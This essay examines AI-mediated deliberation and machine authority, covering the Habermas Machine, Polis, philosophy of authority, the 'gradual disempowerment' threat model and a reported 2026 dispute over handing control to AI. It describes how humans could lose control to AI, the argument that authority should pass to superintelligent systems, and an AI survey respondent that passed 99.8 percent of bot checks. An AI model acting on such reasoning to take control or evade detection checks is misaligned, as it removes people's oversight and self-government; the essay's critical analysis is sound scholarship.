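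The essay raises a similar problem for organisers. An agency can use AI to produce themes, summaries and a polished report after a consultation in which nobody had any influence. Disclosing the use of AI would not reveal this lack of influence. Participants would need access to the original comments and a chance to challenge how the agency categorised them.

**Random selection** is the best of the three for finding out how many people hold a view. If an agency draws names from a reliable list of residents, creating more fake accounts does not make any of them more likely to be chosen. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, but 20,000 comments from people who chose to write in have no meaningful margin. The sample can still mislead if some groups refuse to take part more often than others. Bots can also answer online surveys. In 2025, the political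 scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8 percent of the checks that surveys use to catch bots and careless people. Interviewing people in person would avoid this but cost more.

A sample can't replace open comments, because it will usually miss the few people with special knowledge. A plumber may know that the proposed heaters won't fit in older flats, and the air regulator needs to hear that even if she isn't in the sample. The regulator could use the sample to measure support and the open comments to find facts and arguments, so that sending the plumber's argument 20,000 times would add nothing.

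## Whether machine-made consensus can replace democratic participation

With a random sample and useful comments, the air quality regulator could learn what residents want and which rules would work. If software could supply all of this quickly and accurately, a government might wonder why residents should still take part, and the answer depends on what participation is for.

### What participation is for

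Suppose a town has to decide whether to close its main shopping street to cars. There are at least five reasons to involve the residents:

- **Good decisions.** Shopkeepers know when deliveries arrive, and wheelchair users know which kerbs they can't manage.
- **Equal standing.** Councillors have more influence than other people, but every resident has one vote on who sits on the council.
- **Answerable power.** Residents can question the councillors and remove them.
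- **Acceptance by losers.** A driver who loses a fair vote has a reason to live with the result.
- **Formation of citizens.** By taking part, people learn to weigh interests other than their own.

Lazar and Manuali defend a similar list, and add that public debate can change what people want. They treat equal standing, answerable power and civic virtue as valuable in themselves, and the other goods as valuable for their results. If good decisions were all that mattered, a sufficiently accurate system could make them alone, but the other four reasons are harder for software to satisfy.

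Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* argues that taking part in politics forms citizens. In ancient Athens, about 30,000 men had political rights. Their Assembly met some 40 times a year, and most of them spent a year on the council that set its agenda. A few administrators could have decided faster, but the essay argues that the slower system was meant to produce citizens. Alexis de Tocqueville similarly defended American juries, though he thought judges were quicker and made fewer legal errors. On this view, software that collects preferences more efficiently gives nobody the experience of governing.

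The essay relies on history and philosophy, and does not measure whether taking part makes people better citizens. It also concedes that most people in modern democracies take part only by voting every few years. The argument is therefore strongest where software would replace something people already do, such as serving on a jury or speaking at a town meeting.

### The loser's right to check the result

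Lazar and Manuali accept that summaries of public comments can serve democracy if they are accurate. They worry that models capture what most people said but miss rare, important points, such as a warning from the few people a policy would seriously harm. Human summarisers are biased too, but their separate biases partly cancel out, while one model's bias would affect every summary. Much of Lazar and Manuali's evidence on accuracy dates from 2024 or earlier. Newer models are probably more accurate, but any bias in a newer model would still affect every summary.

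One argument against replacing voting with machine-made consensus is that people who lose would have less reason to accept the result. A procedure for settling competing interests has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. Majority voting meets these conditions. For example, a driver who loses a vote about a shopping street can ask for a recount. If a language model writes the winning statement instead, she cannot reproduce the result or rule out tampering.

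This is only partly true of the Habermas Machine. Its participants rank the statements they see, and anyone could recount those rankings with the same voting rule. But participants cannot check why the system showed them those statements rather than others. A human committee can be just as opaque when it drafts a motion, and people accept this because they can amend the motion or vote it down. The argument is therefore very strong against a system that makes the final decision, but weaker against one that only writes proposals.

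Lazar and Manuali also doubt that politics lacks proposals. They suspect generated statements win support because they are vague or because participants have little at stake. The experiments can't settle this, since no law depended on the results.

Another problem with predicted votes is that systems using them treat preferences as fixed, so nobody can change her mind after hearing from a neighbour who uses a wheelchair. Replacing voters with stand-ins may also lose the benefit of many separate judgments. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, if 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of being right and judge independently, their majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If 101 stand-ins all repeat the judgment of one model that is right 60 percent of the time, their majority will also be right only 60 percent of the time.

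Lazar and Manuali would use language models in what they call the informal public sphere, where people talk, read the news and form groups before officials make decisions. Models could moderate discussions, reorder social media feeds to make them less divisive, translate or simplify government information, and help people in online forums learn what others believe. A poor summary can still mislead people there, but it does not make decisions for them.

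### Is agreement the right goal?

In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers objects to treating agreement as the goal. She draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict permanently. A resident who wants a quiet street and one who wants to park outside the chemist's could understand each other perfectly and still disagree. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe likewise thinks that politics manages conflicts that reasoning cannot remove, and that people should resist the drive towards consensus.

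On this view, democracy is valuable partly because people who lose keep their rights and can form an opposition and try again. Wichers argues that the designers of the Habermas Machine made a political choice when they set agreement as the goal before anyone took part. The researchers also chose the topics for the participants, generating questions with a language model and then vetting them to reduce the risk of offensive comments.

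Palomo Hernández (2025) similarly argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the machine's design narrows the realm of the political and gives humans a secondary role. The machine's name is also slightly misleading, because Jürgen Habermas did not expect every political discussion to end in agreement and accepted that many conflicts would need a fair compromise or a majority vote.

The objection fits what the machine does, since it has to produce a single statement and its designers counted reduced division among its successes. However, its revised statements gave minorities slightly more than proportional weight, so by that rough measure it did not override their views.

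Wichers goes further and calls the problem "categorical", because any AI system has to optimise for something and so favours some values over others. But the same objection applies to voting rules, since requiring a two-thirds majority favours the status quo and majority voting favours the larger side. An AI system can also aim to describe disagreement accurately. Polis maps opposing clusters, and generative social choice produced five different statements on abortion. The Habermas Machine's designers say it could also report where a group agrees and disagrees.

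The stronger part of the objection concerns who chose the goal. A legislature or the voters can change a two-thirds rule, but participants usually have no way to change a model's objective. Wichers points out that publishing the code does not solve this, because people who can read a value judgment may still be unable to contest it. If the town's residents had voted to seek a compromise over the street, they could use a consensus system without anyone else having chosen that goal for them.

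Processes run by people can also suppress conflict. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) criticise the EU's citizens' panels as well as the Habermas Machine. They argue that the panels' organisers heavily neutralised political conflict. A human facilitator who wants a tidy report has much the same incentive to smooth over disagreement as a developer who wants high approval ratings.

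### Deliberation without meeting

In CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra asks readers to imagine people in separate pods who make policy by talking only to the Habermas Machine. Sætra doubts that this counts as deliberation, because trust, empathy and respect come from dealing with other people, including when they are angry or difficult. The researchers who tested the machine measured whether participants endorsed its statements and whether their opinions converged, but not whether they came to respect those who disagreed with them.

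In surveys afterwards, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and they almost never reported unwanted pressure. That is encouraging, but people can learn what their opponents think without liking them any better. Working alone also has advantages that Sætra gives little weight. Nobody can dominate the discussion, and shy people can write what they think without facing the neighbours they disagree with.

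Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, is harsher about the field, calling most such tools an "engineers' democracy" that offers improved surveys. The Habermas Machine does more than a survey because participants respond to a draft and sometimes change their minds, but they never have to justify their views to each other.

Sætra also worries that people will treat an AI-written statement as neutral and examine it less carefully. The participants did examine the statements, but the procedure required each of them to write a critique. If the town published only the final statement about its shopping street, other residents would not be asked to critique it and might not know what the critics had said.

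### The case for AI mediation

Defenders of machine-made consensus begin with how badly democratic participation works now. The Habermas Machine's designers cite the US system for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and others took part in public consultations that led to a widely praised new algorithm, but the process took 20 years.

Citizens' assemblies are quicker but leave almost everyone out. In *The Algorithmic Hand*, Peixoto (2025) notes that the people excluded may not recognise themselves in the result. The Irish assembly that considered abortion had only 99 members, and its proposals gained political force when voters approved them in a referendum. Larger deliberations could also give more people the benefits of taking part, such as a better understanding of the issues.

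The designers argue that AI mediation could ease all three parts of Fishkin's trilemma, which sets inclusion, equality and careful thought against each other:

- **Inclusion.** A model can read thousands of opinions in the time a human mediator needs for a few.
- **Equality.** Organisers can publish the voting rule and, if they want, choose one that gives minorities more protection.
- **Careful thought.** An AI assistant could answer factual questions, or help someone who finds writing difficult to express her view.

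The experiments left much of this plan untested. The designers warn that participants may misrepresent their views when real decisions are at stake, for example by exaggerating their opposition to pull the statement towards them. So far, the evidence supports only the claim that AI can add some reflection to a large consultation. An ordinary vote already includes everyone equally, so adding even a little reflection would be an improvement, though participants would still get far less than an assembly offers its members.

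The designers see the machine's statements as material that people can debate further, revise or reject, and they do not propose that the machine make binding policy. Critics who say that the machine replaces politics are therefore objecting to a use that its designers also reject. But a council short of time might still adopt a popular statement without further debate.

### Assisting without replacing judgment

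Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, try to distinguish AI that helps democratic participation from AI that replaces it. They want AI to preserve people's agency, encourage mutual respect, include people equally, and add to active citizenship rather than replace it. In practice, a model could be used to prompt reflection with questions, group thousands of comments, and keep discussions civil, while the participants would still write the opinions and reach the conclusions.

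AI can discover a consensus among positions people wrote, as Polis does, or generate a new one, as the Habermas Machine does. The distinction is useful, but discovery also involves choices, since Polis's ranking can change with the number of clusters it finds. If people get to vote on a generated statement, it can also be easier to challenge than a discovered one.

Some evidence shows that AI can help people discuss an issue without pushing them towards a view. In an experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, a language model suggested more considerate ways to phrase messages in political arguments. The conversations improved, but the participants' policy attitudes did not shift. Enríquez found that an AI that only asked people to explain their own arguments made their positions less extreme without making them feel less in control.

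A pluralist would be wary of counting the second result as a success, because moderate positions are not always better. Most people once considered votes for women an extreme idea, for example. Enríquez and colleagues also call for AI systems that support "consensus-building discourse" and for benchmarks that include consensus formation. If developers trained discussion tools to score well on such a benchmark, they would bring back the problem Wichers describes, even in tools that do not write group statements.

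Enríquez and colleagues warn that if AI produces agreement without human deliberation, people will miss the civic learning that makes agreement valuable. They propose making AI help optional, offering several suggestions instead of one, and requiring people to approve anything the AI writes. They reply to critics that the alternative is often a social media platform designed to hold people's attention, which does not give them much self-government either. This is a good argument for better discussion tools, but it does not show that the tools' output should decide anything.

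### The AI penalty

None of this helps if people refuse to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) tested whether AI puts people off joining. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, using quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each person read about six tasks in running a public deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers randomly described three as done by AI and three as done by humans. After each description, they asked how interested the person would be in joining and how good the process seemed.

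When AI did the task, people's interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower (about 0.15 standard deviations). Their ratings of quality fell by a similar number of points (about 0.22 standard deviations). Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the AI penalty. People particularly disliked having AI summarise content, organise arguments and combine opinions, which are the tasks researchers tend to find most promising. They had no such objection to AI fact-checking.

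The average effect is small, but it varied with people's attitudes. Each extra point of concern about AI's risks increased the penalty to willingness by about 0.13. For someone otherwise average, being two points more worried than average would raise the penalty from 0.30 to about

0.30 + 2 × 0.13 = 0.56,

while being two points less worried would nearly remove it. People who saw more benefits in AI also showed a smaller penalty.

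Organisers already struggle to recruit people who have little interest in politics. If people who distrust AI also stayed away, that would weaken equal standing, because a group could end up with less influence on an issue for a reason unrelated to the issue itself.

The German respondents only read short descriptions, so the experiment can't show how they would feel after using a system. Many people who tried the Habermas Machine liked it, but they had already agreed to take part in a study. Someone deciding whether to answer an invitation from the council is in much the same position as the German respondents. Attitudes may also have changed since early 2025, and they could differ in other countries.

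The penalty complicates Sætra's worry about neutrality. People who trust AI may examine its statements too little, while people who distrust it may never see them. The participants in a consensus system could therefore be unusually willing to accept what it produces.

### Losers' consent

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people on the losing side of a decision to accept it as legitimate. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could increase it by showing people the experiences behind other participants' views. Their 181 US participants voted on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, considering race and gender in hiring, and strongly favouring domestic applicants over foreign ones.

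The researchers randomly assigned some participants to first spend 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. They also randomly assigned some to explore a map that placed interviewees by how strongly a model predicted they would support the proposal. Participants using the map could open interviewees' profiles and listen to recordings of them describing relevant experiences. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against their vote.

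| Outcome | Effect of the map on people who had not been interviewed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Understanding how the group reached the decision | +0.77 |
| Trust in the decision | +0.71 |
| Willingness to abide by it | +0.34 (*p* = 0.06) |
| Feeling that their input mattered | +0.29 (*p* = 0.06) |
| Actual support for the policy | No clear change |

People therefore trusted a decision more without coming to agree with it, as losers' consent requires. The map also increased respect for people with other views, though it did not clearly make participants more willing to talk to them. Some participants said hearing a voice made an opinion feel as if it came from a real person.

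The interview had less effect. It made people feel more heard but did not significantly raise their trust. Among people who had done the interview, the map's effect on trust was only about 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so took losing harder. Asking people for their opinions may therefore not make them accept defeat. One participant who had been interviewed said that if a proposal failed, "I wouldn't feel that I was heard."

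The comparison also favored the map, because people who did not see it got very little explanation of the result. One of them thought the process might be "rigged". A page of ordinary vote totals and written reasons might have achieved some of the same gain. The study can't separate the effect of the recordings from the effect of seeing how opinion was divided.

More troublingly, the results did not come from a vote. The researchers decided beforehand that everyone would lose, and chose which profiles to show so that average support on the map matched the announced outcome. This was a sensible way to study losing, but it means the map raised trust in decisions the group had never made. A government could do the same with a real decision. Higher trust is therefore poor evidence that a process is legitimate unless outsiders can check the votes and see how organisers chose the profiles.

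### How Team Mirai used AI

In Japan's lower house election in February 2026, the new party Team Mirai used an AI chatbot to explain its proposals and collect reactions. According to Wichers, the chatbot handled more than 38,000 questions and gathered over 6,000 suggestions. Many voters wanted relief from rising prices, and other parties promised to cut the consumption tax. But a significant minority doubted a cut was wise, partly because the tax funds social programmes.

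Team Mirai chose to represent the doubters. It won 11 seats with over three million votes, almost 7 percent of the total and more than double its target. Wichers considers this a democratic use of AI because the chatbot was not used to produce agreement. The party's politicians decided which concerns to take up and defended that choice in public, and voters could accept or reject it.

This does not prove that the party won the seats because of the chatbot, and an ordinary poll might have revealed the same doubts about the tax cut. The people who sent questions were volunteers, but that matters less for a party than for a government consultation. A party can choose to represent a minority, and the election then shows how many people agree.

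The case also shows a limit to how well voters can hold a party to account. After the party published part of the chatbot's code, outsiders could see that the chatbot blocked certain terms, which restricted its replies on some issues. Anthropic had also set limits on Claude, the model the chatbot ran on. It is unclear whether the party knew which specific words were blocked. Voters could judge Team Mirai's position on the consumption tax when they voted, but they couldn't object to the list of blocked terms before the code was published because they didn't know it existed.

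### Four tests of substitution

These arguments suggest four questions for deciding whether a system supports participation or replaces it.

Participants need a way to reject the question they are asked or add another one. If the town asks only how to close its shopping street, it has already excluded the view of a resident who wants to keep it open.

A system should be able to report that residents disagree and explain why. If it always has to produce a joint statement, officials can't tell a real compromise from wording that hides the disagreement.

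Residents should either vote on the decision themselves or be able to question and remove whoever makes it. A company that supplies the model does not meet the second condition, and neither does an unelected facilitator.

**Can the losing side reopen a decision?** One participant in Fulay and colleagues' study said they would respect a decision they disliked, then added, "Can I protest it? Can I write letters? Yes." The right to try again can prevent terrible mistakes. In 427 BC the Athenian Assembly voted to kill the men of Mytilene, a city that had rebelled. The next day it debated the question again and narrowly reversed itself, and a ship carrying the new order arrived just in time to stop the massacre.

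| System | Who sets the agenda | May disagreement stand? | Who decides | Can losers reopen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polis in Taiwan's Uber consultation | Organisers chose the question, and participants wrote most statements | Yes, as separate clusters | Officials and legislators | Yes, through ordinary politics |
| Habermas Machine experiments | Researchers | Only within a joint statement | Nobody, because the result bound no one | Participants could criticise one draft |
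| Predicted votes, if a government counted them | Whoever lists the policies | Yes, as votes for and against | The model's predictions | Only if citizens can see and correct their votes |
| Team Mirai's chatbot | The party, with suggestions from voters | Yes | The party's politicians, for its own platform | Yes, at the next election |

The answers depend as much on how people use the software as on the software itself. The town could have the Habermas Machine draft a plan for its street, publish the objections beside it, and hold a vote in which residents could also choose to leave the street as it is. It could also close the street for a one-year trial and vote again afterwards. The same draft would replace participation if the council adopted it the next morning because 70 percent of participants had approved of the wording.

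## Whether better judgment gives a machine the right to decide

Suppose the town bought a system that, year after year, made better decisions about its streets than the council did, by the residents' own standards. Many objections to machine decisions concern mistakes, so it helps to assume that the system makes fewer than people do. The town would still have to decide whether the system's outputs were advice or orders. In philosophy, authority means a right to give orders that other people have a duty to follow.

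### Raz on authority as a service

Joseph Raz defended authority as a service to the people under it. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that a person normally has authority over someone who would act better on the reasons she already has by following his directives than by deciding for herself. His directives must be based on those reasons, but they replace her own weighing of them rather than adding one more thing to consider. Two business partners who take a dispute to an arbitrator, for example, gain nothing if each then acts on his original opinion.

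Raz was writing about people and governments. A machine may be unable to give an order in his sense, but whoever runs it could adopt its output as an order. Even then, its authority would depend on the person and the subject. Raz pointed out that a government may have authority over most people on drug safety but not over an expert pharmacologist, who has less to gain from following it. Similarly, a system that judged traffic better than most residents would not, for that reason alone, have authority over a traffic engineer who knew more, or over anyone on schools.

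In a 2006 article, Raz spelled out a further condition, that authority extends only to matters on which acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. An excellent matchmaker may know whom someone should marry, but that doesn't give the matchmaker the right to choose for them.

Stephen Darwall objected that Raz's test shows only that following someone would be wise. A saver might retire richer if she obeyed a financial adviser, but the adviser has no right to order her to save, or to claim that she has wronged him if she buys a boat. Raz can answer that people should decide for themselves how to use their own money. That answer doesn't cover matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself, and there Darwall's objection seems correct. A patient who foolishly ignores a system's excellent advice about her diet has not disobeyed anyone.

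### Estlund's objection and the epistocrat's reply

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund objected to rule by experts with a question: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepted that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them, but he denied that this knowledge gives them a right to rule. He argued that power over people needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view among them, and that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Any test of expertise may also select people who share a bias that nobody has identified.

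The same problem would arise with an accurate machine. Someone has to decide what counts as a good result before anyone can measure the machine's record. If the town scores the system on journey times, a resident who cares more about clean air can accept every number in the record and still reject the conclusion.

Estlund held that democracy has authority partly because it tends to decide better than chance. He also thought that authority can sometimes bind people without their consent. In one of his examples, a flight attendant orders an uninjured passenger to help after a crash, and the passenger must obey even if he refuses to accept her authority, because that refusal would be wrong. A system directing cars out of a flooded valley might have similar authority, since hardly anyone can reasonably object to escaping a flood. The same authority would be harder to justify for a system that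 plans a town's streets, because people can reasonably object to almost any plan.

Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) defends epistocracy, a system in which political power depends partly on knowledge or competence. Brennan asks what gives ignorant voters the right to rule, since voters exercise power over other people, as jurors do. It would be wrong to enforce the verdict of a jury that convicted someone without listening to the evidence. Brennan argues that citizens likewise have a right not to have high-stakes decisions imposed on them by people who decide incompetently or in bad faith. He therefore needs to show only that incompetence can disqualify people from ruling, not that knowledge entitles anyone to rule.

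One of his proposals is close to government by machine. Officials would record citizens' votes, test their political knowledge, and estimate how the same public would vote if it were well informed. Suppose 750 of 1,000 voters fail the test and 40 percent of them support a measure, while 60 percent of the 250 who pass support it. The actual vote is

0.40 × 750 + 0.60 × 250 = 450,

so the measure fails with 45 percent. If everyone voted like the people who passed, it would win with 60 percent.

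A serious version would compare people of the same age, income, race and so on. But people who pass may also have safer jobs. If the statisticians have no data on job security, some of the extra support for the measure will reflect the interests of people with that security. This is the kind of hidden bias that Estlund had in mind. A better model could reduce the bias, though voters would have trouble checking that it had.

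Brennan's argument is persuasive as a complaint about careless voting but weaker as a case for letting a machine decide. Dismissing an incompetent jury does not entitle the best-informed person in the gallery to give the verdict. The machine's supporters would have to show that it is competent, that its owners act in good faith, and that less drastic remedies, such as better information for voters, would not be enough. Brennan himself defends epistocracy only if it works better than democracy in practice.

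### A dose, a career and a budget

The three views agree more often than their authors' disagreements suggest, and they come apart mainly over politics.

A patient takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little is useless and too much can cause dangerous bleeding, but a blood test shows whether the dose is right. If a system picks doses better than her doctor does, Raz's account favours following it. Estlund has little to object to, because nobody is ruling the patient if she can refuse the drug. Brennan's principle was written for politics, but it suggests a complaint against a doctor who insists on choosing the dose himself and does it worse. The strongest case for the machine is therefore a case against the doctor's discretion, and it doesn't weaken the patient's right to refuse.

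A system might predict, on good evidence, that a 19-year-old would be more satisfied as a nurse than as a cellist. Raz's condition about deciding for oneself means the system has no authority over her choice. Raz also thought that people create some of their reasons by committing to a project, so part of what would make music the right choice may not exist until she chooses it. Brennan's argument doesn't apply, because the 19-year-old is mostly taking risks with her own life. She may still want to know the prediction.

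**A national budget.** Whoever sets the budget has to pass Raz's test for each citizen separately, and a budget that serves a pensioner's reasons may not serve a student's. Still, everyone is better off if the government settles on one budget, which gives people some reason to accept a decision they think is mistaken. Estlund's objection applies fully, since people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about how to divide money between care homes and schools. As evidence of public ignorance, Brennan can cite US surveys in which people guessed that foreign aid takes about a quarter of the federal budget, when it takes about 1 percent.

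Governments already split such decisions. In the UK, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. A parliament could similarly set priorities for a budget and let a system find the cheapest way to meet them. This would keep much of the benefit of better judgment without giving the machine the right to choose the goals. The two roles can never be fully separated, because lowering inflation quickly can put more people out of work than lowering it slowly, and the target alone may not determine how much unemployment is acceptable.

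### How reasonable delegations add up

Raz's test applies to one matter at a time, so a society could pass it many times and still reach an outcome it would not have chosen. Suppose 20 public agencies each consider giving their casework to AI, which would save each agency €5 million a year. Each transfer would also weaken the country's ability to govern without AI, because fewer people would learn the work and fewer suppliers would support the old systems. Suppose this loss costs the country €30 million per transfer, spread evenly over the 20 agencies.

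An agency compares its saving of €5 million with its own share of the harm, which is €1.5 million, and delegates. When all 20 agencies do this, they save €100 million and cause €600 million of harm, even though none of them miscalculated or was careless. The figures are invented, and if each delegation caused less than €5 million of harm, the delegations would be worth it even in total. But an agency looking only at its own accounts could not tell which situation it was in.

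Competition adds to the pressure to hand decisions to machines. A company that keeps people in charge of its pricing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country may fear a similar disadvantage if it keeps people in charge of its army. Studies of individual conversations, such as the research on situational disempowerment, would not detect this loss of human control, because each user may be well served.

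### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose most of their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight, buy things and cooperate. As AI replaces that participation, institutions would have less reason to respond to people. The process could go as follows:

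1. Companies replace workers with cheaper AI. Workers who are not needed gain nothing by threatening to strike or resign.
2. Wages become a smaller share of income, so companies pay less attention to what ordinary people want to buy.
3. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI companies' profits and less from people's earnings. They depend less on having a healthy, educated and cooperative population.
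4. Governments use AI for administration, policing and defence, and no longer need officials and soldiers who might refuse an order.
5. AI produces more of the news, entertainment and conversation through which people form their views, including their views about AI.
6. The changes reinforce each other. Rich AI companies lobby for favourable laws, the laws speed up automation, and people find it harder to organise against either.

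People's leverage over a government could shrink if less of its revenue came from their work. If that share is 60 percent, a strike by a quarter of the workforce puts about 15 percent of revenue at risk. If it is 10 percent, the same strike puts 2.5 percent at risk, which a government could easily ignore.

Governments have sometimes depended on their soldiers' cooperation at decisive moments. In the Philippines in 1986, large parts of the army abandoned Ferdinand Marcos rather than fire on crowds, and he fled. An army of obedient machines would not have deserted him, even if ordered to fire on the crowds.

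Kulveit and colleagues also compare the future they describe with states that are funded by oil revenue and so can neglect their citizens. The evidence on such states is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a much longer period, found in 2011 that resource wealth did not generally make them more authoritarian. Oil states still needed people for most other work, so neither result is strong evidence about a state that hardly needs them.

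### Could ownership, law or votes preserve control?

The most direct answer to the argument is that people could own the machines. Citizens with shares in AI companies, or in a public fund that held them, would have an income whether or not anyone needed their labour. Norway has put its oil money into a public fund and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegian workers. Ownership also depends on someone enforcing it. Shareholders who can't follow what a company's systems are doing may have formal authority over it but little real authority. This is a reason to distribute ownership early, while people still have the leverage to insist on it.

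The law protects people whether or not they are useful. Courts uphold the property rights of retired people and the rights of children, though both groups do little paid work. But retired people vote, and children have parents who vote and work. Laws also protect people only while officials apply them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do more of the work of drafting, interpreting and enforcing law. Still, this doesn't show that courts would stop enforcing these protections, and institutions often outlast the conditions that produced them.

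Of the three, votes are the hardest to reconcile with the argument, since citizens keep their votes when they lose their jobs. If automation reduced most people's incomes, a majority would have a strong motive to vote for redistribution. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that voters may not see what is happening, may rely on AI to interpret it, and may face a government that finds it easier to ignore them. That is possible, but only if several safeguards fail together, and slowly enough that nobody organises to stop it.

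Another objection is that well-designed AI would prevent the problem, because an assistant that served each person faithfully could warn her that she was losing influence and help her act with others. But users' interests can still conflict when every assistant is faithful. An assistant that serves a company's managers will help them replace workers if that is what they want. Good assistants might help those workers coordinate, but they would not restore the bargaining power people had when others needed their work.

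The argument is best read as describing a pressure that could weaken human control even without malice or an accident. Nobody has shown how strong that pressure is or at what point the loss of control would become irreversible.

### How 272 experts rated the loss of agency

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

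One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", and 127 of the experts reported expertise in it. Its definition covers both people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce people's control. The possible results it lists are feeling disempowered, being less able to shape a fulfilling life and becoming "cognitively enfeebled". Someone could suffer any one of these without the others, so a single rating is hard to interpret.

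For each risk they knew about, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that current practices continued, then assuming that governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

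Loss of agency was not among the five most severe risks, which had average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5 if current practices continued. With pragmatic efforts, experts gave every risk at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. Only five risks stayed above 10 percent, and loss of agency was not one of them, so its chance was between 5 and about 10 percent. Power centralisation, meaning the concentration of power and resources in those who control AI, was in both groups of five. Experts put its chance of catastrophe at 18 percent under current practices and 11 percent with pragmatic efforts. The panel therefore seems to have worried more about who would hold power than about people giving up decisions, though gradual disempowerment would involve both.

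These percentages are opinions. They could be too high, because people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. They could also be too low, because five years is a short time for a gradual process. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to rights and democratic norms, but had no category for losing control over one's life. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster than a slow social change.

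In written comments, one expert gave catastrophe a 10 percent chance under current practices and still 5 percent with pragmatic efforts, because cheap safeguards seldom address gradual disempowerment. Another chose loss of agency as a top concern because the problem was neglected and the chance to prevent the worst outcomes might come within five years. Experts disagreed about who is responsible for acting. One held users primarily responsible because so much depends on how carefully they delegate, while another put developers first because their designs determine how much autonomy users keep.

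If Kulveit and colleagues are right, neither answer is enough, because neither a careful user nor a single developer can preserve a government's dependence on its citizens. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the study's team, similarly suggests that risks from competition or from replacing human labour may need competition policy and labour protections as well as safeguards on the models.

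### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies began quarreling publicly over whether to hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. On November 25, Madison Mills (2026) of Axios wrote in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so outsiders can't tell how many employees hold this view.

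According to the report, supporters of handing control to AI draw an analogy with self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. By the same reasoning, if AI could cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, he said that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". But he had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that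 Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Executives at other companies took the opposite side, at least in public. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, called the expectation of a handover "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", and added that not everyone who expects one thinks it would be good.

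Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He wrote that he opposes AI governing society but often favours AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its reporting. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

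He also accused rival executives, without naming them, of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, as Constantin reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". All these companies sell systems that take over more and more work, and Anthropic had listed its shares a week earlier, so each had commercial reasons to present itself as the defender of human control.

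The two camps' stated positions are close. Nobody quoted by name in the reports proposed that AI should rule or that people should stop automating tasks. The distinction between governing and completing a task is sound, and Estlund's question explains why. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, whereas a law banning human driving would exercise power over everyone. A good safety record would give a legislature a reason to consider such a ban, but the ban would still need the legislature's approval. Brennan's argument would support it more strongly than Raz's would, because bad drivers endanger other people.

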